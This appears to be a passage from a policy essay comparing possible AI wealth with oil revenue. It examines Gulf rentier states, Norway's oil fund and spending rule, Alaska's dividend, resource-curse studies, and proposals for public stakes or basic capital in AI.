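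The history of the Gulf suggests that losing traditional work isn't enough to cause this kind of devastation. Pearl diving, once the region's main industry, collapsed in the 1930s when Japanese cultured pearls and the Depression ruined the market. Oil later made herding much less important, and foreigners filled most of the new private-sector jobs. Yet Gulf citizens kept their land, language, religion and local rulers, and became far richer. The confiscation of land and children probably did more harm to colonised peoples than the loss of work. Still, most Gulf citizens who want a job can get one from the state. Even if they produce little, the routine and status may matter to them, and people living on a basic income might have neither.

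Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous history to illustrate a milder outcome. They point out that many Indigenous artists in North America have new tools and wider audiences, and that tribes have stronger links with one another, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Human culture could likewise flourish in an AI-dominated economy while losing its influence over society's direction.

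The rentier comparison fits best when a government collects the AI income and still treats its people as members entitled to a share. Colonial displacement is a closer comparison when powerful outsiders want what people have but don't need their work. Settlers in North America and Australia wanted land they could farm themselves or with labour from elsewhere, so they had a reason to remove the people already there. Gulf rulers could grow rich from oil without removing most of their people. AI companies could also leave people alone if they needed only a modest amount of land and power, but if their demand grew without limit, even a generous payment might not let people keep their homes.

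Displacement is also a greater danger across borders. Citizens of a country that imports AI can't vote in the country where the owners live, and they have no customary claim on the owners' wealth. They would be in a worse position than Gulf migrants, whose employers at least need their work.

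## Norway, Alaska and institutions that bind resource revenue

The Gulf monarchies share oil money on terms their rulers choose. Norway and Alaska also receive a lot of oil money, but in both places rules limit how much of it politicians can spend, and voters can remove those politicians. Drago and Laine cite Norway as a country that escaped the resource curse through good government alone. Plans for sharing AI wealth often borrow from Norway's oil fund or Alaska's annual payment to its residents.

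### How Norway collects and spends oil money

An oil company in Norway that makes a profit of 100 kroner pays 22 kroner in ordinary company tax, then a special tax of 71.8 per cent on the remaining 78 kroner, or another 56 kroner. The state receives 78 kroner and the company keeps 22, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues*.

Oil companies accept Norway's high tax on their profits because oil earns so much rent and because the state shares their risks. Since 2022 they have deducted investments immediately from the base of the special petroleum tax, and the state refunds its share of any loss. The state therefore bears more than half the cost of a dry well and takes more than half the profit from a good one. Korinek and Lockwood note that a tax on pure rent has to treat gains and losses equally, which governments find hard.

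The state also holds direct stakes in many fields, paying its share of the costs and receiving the same share of the income. Petoro, the state company that manages these stakes, puts them at about 30 per cent of Norway's oil and gas reserves. The government decides how large a stake to keep when it awards a licence, usually before anyone knows how much oil is there. The state also owns 67 per cent of Equinor, a large listed oil company. For 2025, Norsk Petroleum expected the state to receive about 373 billion kroner from taxes on oil companies, 239 billion from the direct stakes and 35 billion from Equinor's dividends.

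The money goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reports that the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026. That is about 2.35 trillion dollars, or roughly 420,000 dollars for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of the fund was in shares and 26 per cent in bonds and similar investments.

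A spending rule limits the Norwegian government's annual withdrawals from the fund to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government expected a return of 4 per cent when parliament adopted the rule in 2001. The government lowered that estimate to 3 per cent from the 2018 budget, according to the Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*.

The 2026 budget illustrates the rule. In autumn 2025 the government expected 521 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026. By May it had raised its estimate to 686 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). Yet it lowered its planned use of fund money by 4.9 billion, to 579 billion or 2.7 per cent of the fund, according to the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget*. Nineteenth-century Peru, by contrast, grew rich by selling guano to Europeans as fertiliser, abolished other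 taxes, borrowed against future sales and defaulted in 1876.

Norway's rule has little legal force. A simple majority in parliament can spend more, and in 2020 it did, to pay for pandemic support. The rule also lets spending rise as the fund grows. The government planned to spend fund money worth 13.1 per cent of the mainland economy's trend output in 2026, up from 12.6 per cent the year before, according to the Norwegian government's *The National Budget 2026* (2025). (The mainland economy is everything except offshore petroleum and shipping.)

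### Norwegians still work, pay taxes and vote

The state planned to spend 2,226 billion kroner in 2026, according to Moja Norwegia's *Norweski rząd chce zmieniać budżet. Gdzie znalazł środki na nowelizację?* (2026). Fund money covers about 26 per cent of that, and taxes and other mainland income have to cover the remaining 1,650 billion or so. If the 686 billion from petroleum is added to the mainland income, petroleum makes up about 29 per cent of the total, close to the 30 per cent that Drago and Laine give. This share is approximate, because officials adjust the fund-spending figure for the business cycle, and it excludes the fund's own earnings.

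Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and they pay income tax and a standard VAT rate of 25 per cent. If the mainland economy shrank by 1 per cent, the state would lose roughly 16 billion kroner a year, so the government has a strong financial reason to provide good schools and honest courts. Norway is evidence that a democracy can receive a great deal of oil money on top of its taxes. Because its citizens' labour has never stopped mattering, it isn't evidence of what would happen if that changed.

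Voters also influence how the government spends the money. The Labour government has no majority, so it had to negotiate its 2027 budget with four other parties. It proposed taking 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7 per cent of the fund (Solsvik and Wagner, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*, 2026). In late November it was still five votes short, according to Moja Norwegia's *Budget 2027* (2026). The parties were arguing about the tax on diesel and had agreed to cheaper kindergartens, more dental care for people over 75 and a smaller income tax cut than the government wanted. Norway doesn't always spend its money well, as the study of its hydropower municipalities found, but its parties have to compete for the support of people who use the services.

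### Alaska's dividend

Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state invests this money and can spend only the earnings. Since 1982 it has used part of the earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children.

The dividend formula in state law takes 21 per cent of the fund's total net income over the last five years and gives half of the result to residents. If that income were 20 billion dollars, 21 per cent would be 4.2 billion, and half of that, shared among 600,000 people, would be 3,500 dollars each.

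Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, expected people who received money from the fund to stop politicians from raiding it, and for a long time they did. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the earnings on public services, and 83 per cent said no.

When oil prices collapsed in 2014, Alaska had few other sources of revenue because it had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut the payment to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the dividend needs approval in the budget every year, regardless of the formula used to calculate it.

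Legislators have since set the dividend themselves. They paid 3,284 dollars in 2022, when oil prices were high and an election was near. In 2025 they paid 1,000 dollars, although the formula would have given more than 3,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also 1,000 dollars, but after inflation the 2025 payment was worth less than a third as much.

The dividend still has defenders. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising to restore full payments. But when he made deep cuts to the state university and other services the following year, his opponents started a campaign to recall him, and he reversed some of the cuts. A 2018 law lets the state take about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year but does not specify how much should go to the dividend, so every year the state has to divide the money between the dividend and services such as schools and health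 care.

Alaska could have brought back its income tax instead of cutting the dividend. Cutting each person's dividend by 2,000 dollars costs a family of four 8,000 dollars whether it earns 40,000 or 400,000, so the poorer family loses 20 per cent of its income and the richer one 2 per cent. A tax would have fallen more heavily on the richer family. But residents can refuse to pay a tax, while the state can cut a dividend without their cooperation. Alaskans can fall back on their wages when the dividend is cut, but people who lived entirely on an AI dividend would have no other income.

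Alaska's protection of its oil fund's principal has held, but its dividend formula failed even though it is written into law. Norway's spending rule has worked much better, though it is only a political commitment. One reason may be that Norway kept its taxes, so its politicians haven't had to choose between breaking the rule and closing schools.

### Whether earlier institutions decide the outcome

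In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik tested whether resources slow growth only in badly governed countries. They argue that entrepreneurs can make money by producing things or by grabbing what others produce, for example through bribery. Where the law is weak, a resource boom makes grabbing more attractive and draws people away from production.

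They compared growth in 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They scored each country's institutions from 0 to 1, using ratings of matters such as corruption, the rule of law and the risk that the government would seize property. By their estimate, the effect of resource exports on yearly growth was

−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

for each unit of resource exports relative to national income. If those exports rose by 10 per cent of national income, a country that scored 0.5 would grow about 0.66 percentage points more slowly each year. A country that scored 1 would grow about 0.1 points faster. The harm disappears at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries exceeded.

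This is weaker evidence about earlier institutions than it looks, because the ratings began only in the early 1980s and resource money could already have damaged a country's institutions by then. The study also measured reliance on resources, so it shares the flaw in Sachs and Warner's work.

Stefania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) looked at democracy instead, using synthetic control to estimate the effects of oil discoveries. As *The Intelligence Curse* summarises the results, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. This fits other studies in which oil had no average effect on existing democracies. These findings are encouraging for countries like the United States, but they don't show which of those countries' traits would protect them. Countries that are democratic when they find oil also tend to be richer,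 and rich democracies rarely break down, with or without oil.

Drago and Laine's main contrast is between Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A critic of their essays objected that these countries differ in too many ways to attribute their different outcomes to institutions. Norway was already fairly rich when it found oil in 1969 and had been at peace since 1945. Congo went through a brutal colonial occupation, and later a long dictatorship and wars that drew in its neighbours. Armed groups can also seize and smuggle its minerals more easily than offshore oil.

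The objection is right about Norway and Sweden. Sweden resembles Norway but has no oil, and comparing the two suggests that oil did Norway's democracy no harm. But the comparison can't show that institutions were the reason, since Sweden has good institutions too. The broader claim about institutions has better support from the 87-country study and from Masi and Ricciuti, despite their weaknesses. It also has theoretical support from Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), which argued that dependence on oil shapes how a state develops, leaving oil exporters with similar weaknesses unless they had already built a capable state.

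Even if institutions did save Norway, other countries may not be able to copy them. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry, says it is "hard to assess" how far they could. In the passage Drago and Laine quote, he points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. A poor autocracy that finds oil can set up a fund within a year, but it would take much longer to develop a political opposition that would notice if the president emptied the fund.

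### AI revenue in established democracies

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which had elections, courts and a tax service long before it had any AI revenue. In this respect it resembles Norway, so Holden's warning applies mainly to other countries.

But Norway's oil money came on top of its taxes, whereas AI revenue might have to replace lost income tax. A government would then need the money to maintain its services, so saving would be much harder than it was for Norway.

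A fund would have to be enormous to make up for lost wages. If a fund as large per person as Norway's paid out 3 per cent of its value a year, each person would get about 12,600 dollars. A fund of that size per person for the United States would need more than 140 trillion dollars, more than the world produces in a year. AI might make shares valuable enough for such a fund to be possible, but only if the government already owned many of them.

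Norway also had decades to build its institutions. It introduced the special tax in 1975, passed a law creating the fund in 1990, made the first deposit in 1996 and adopted the spending rule in 2001, 32 years after the discovery of oil. AI revenue is growing much faster than Norway's oil revenue did. Drago and Laine want governments to speed up courts and legislatures for a related reason, since a president using AI could otherwise act long before anyone could stop him.

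Governments also could not copy Norway's special tax on oil yet. If the United States had applied that tax, including its refund for losses, to OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, the government would have owed the company about $6 billion. The government could still come out ahead if large profits followed, but the payment would be hard to defend to voters in the meantime.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI

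Norway could demand large stakes because it controlled the seabed. Governments don't own AI, so they have to offer something else in exchange for shares. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026), an academic proposal rather than a bill, suggests that firms receiving major research grants, public computing or government contracts give 1 to 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund. The fund would also receive part of a new charge on automated production, which would be lower for firms that trained workers or created new kinds of jobs.

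Stakes of this size wouldn't produce much income. If the companies were worth 10 trillion dollars in total and each gave the fund a 5 per cent stake, the fund would hold 500 billion dollars. A 3 per cent payout would come to about 44 dollars a year for each American. Under Syed and colleagues' plan, citizens would get less than that, because the fund would also pay for education, public services and insurance for displaced workers. The dividend would then compete with services for money, as it does in Alaska.

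The United States made a deal of this kind in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised the company. The stake resembles Norway's ownership of Equinor, but the US government did not set up a fund to hold the shares or adopt a rule about who should benefit from them.

AI companies have also suggested public funds. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth and could pay them returns directly, as Alaska does. OpenAI left open how governments and AI companies would pay for the fund. In these proposals, neither company committed to hand over any shares.

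A company could adopt a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share exceptionally high profits. Korinek and Lockwood list such clauses among the measures that could prepare a country for AI, but OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt them. The company once capped its investors' returns, and any profits beyond the cap were to go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the caps when it restructured in October 2025 and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares. That stake is still worth a great deal, but the public had no vote on the change.

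Korinek and Lockwood make a better case for governments acquiring stakes early, as insurance against uncertainty about how much AI will change the economy. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, the shares might be worth little, but governments could still tax wages. If it replaced most workers, the shares could become very valuable just as wage tax revenue collapsed. A government that waited until then would have to buy at the higher price, tax the owners or seize the shares.

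A government could also afford smaller payments sooner than a full basic income. In Nayebi's model, cutting the transfer from 11 to 5 per cent of output lowers the required productivity gain from 5.6 times to about 3.3 times, if the government captures about 15 per cent of AI income.

### Shares or payments

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey ideas for sharing AI wealth and favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the ownership of capital, and a basic income funded by taxes on capital. They expect the owners of computing hardware and robots to receive nearly all income once AI can do every essential task, so a policy that doesn't reach these owners would do little about inequality. In the United States, ownership of public companies' shares is already far more concentrated than income.

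Their analysis concerns inequality, which both policies could reduce, but the policies would have quite different effects on political voice. A basic income goes through the government's budget, so politicians can cut it, as Alaska's politicians cut the state's dividend. If people owned shares directly, companies would pay them dividends, and a government that wanted the money would have to tax it or take their shares. It could still do either, but citizens would have a legal right to defend.

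The weakness of direct ownership is that people can sell their shares. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor Russians sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen built up huge holdings. A government could forbid sales. Alaska effectively does, because its residents have no individual share of the fund to sell.

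Congress took a small step towards universal basic capital in 2025 by creating investment accounts for children, with a government deposit of 1,000 dollars for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts hold funds that track American share prices, so they include publicly traded AI companies. At a return of 7 per cent a year, the deposit would grow to about 3,400 dollars by the child's eighteenth birthday, which would be useful but wouldn't replace a wage.

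### Keeping people economically relevant

Drago and Laine also suggest a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies, which would have to pay a set percentage directly to citizens. The constitution could also, or instead, require governments to meet people's basic needs. A percentage written into the constitution would correct the weakness of Alaska's formula, which legislators can ignore. But Drago and Laine treat these measures as preparation for a time when many people no longer produce much of value, which they would rather delay.

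In its chapter on remedies, *The Intelligence Curse* argues that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable", because people would have to build and defend the institutions while losing the economic power that makes politicians listen to them. Elsewhere it warns against relying on any arrangement that leaves people comfortable but powerless, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point.

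They want companies to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. A small firm might adapt a cheap, openly available model using what it knows about its customers, while its staff supplied the judgement. States and companies would then have their own reasons to invest in people, even if no one passed a law or kept a promise. More people could also gain skills and own AI businesses before their labour lost its value.

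Helping people work alongside AI protects them better than a dividend while it lasts, because it keeps both the investment link and the bargaining link in place. But the competition that Drago and Laine expect to push workers out would also push firms to stop using tools that need a human operator once fully automatic ones were cheaper. They accept that fully automatic systems may win in the long run and that this approach is not a permanent solution.

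They support their case with an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary soldiers, and power and wealth spread more widely. The example fits their claim that technology affects who has power. But armies adopted iron because it helped them win, not because anyone wanted a more equal society, so the example is poor evidence that a society can choose a technology for its political effects.

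There may also be less time than Drago and Laine thought. In April 2025 they cited METR, which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. They expected it to be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time, and almost nine before it could do the same for year-long tasks, which implies that the length doubles about every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for METR's 80 per cent measure at 4.2 months. At that rate, AI would reach those two lengths in about 2029 and 2030. These are mostly well-defined software tasks, and Drago and Laine reasonably expect AI to take longer to master vaguer work.

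For the period after that, they imagine everyone having an AI agent that knows their values and earns money for them. The state would tax that income. But if the agent did the work, customers would have little reason to care whose agent it was, and people with more computing power could run better ones. The law would have to guarantee each person an agent and the resources to run it. That would be much closer to universal basic capital than to a job, and it would depend on institutions too.

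Public ownership conflicts with another aim of *The Intelligence Curse*, which opposes putting AI under a single national authority because whoever ran it would control most of the economy. A government that took as large a share of AI profits as Norway takes of oil profits would become the main recipient of the income, as oil governments are. Norway reduces this danger by investing the money in thousands of foreign companies, usually with small stakes, and by giving the fund's managers no role in running the oil industry. An AI fund could also hold small stakes in many companies and leave their management to others, but it would need a very broad portfolio to replace much lost income. The United States would have trouble investing abroad as Norway does, because so many of the companies it would want to own are American.

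Drago and Laine's preference for keeping people in work makes most sense as a way to give voters time to negotiate. Norway set its terms before companies drilled, when it could still refuse them a licence. Voters who still have jobs could demand public stakes in AI on similar terms, and could strike if the government refused. If they waited until AI had replaced them, they would have only their votes to bargain with.
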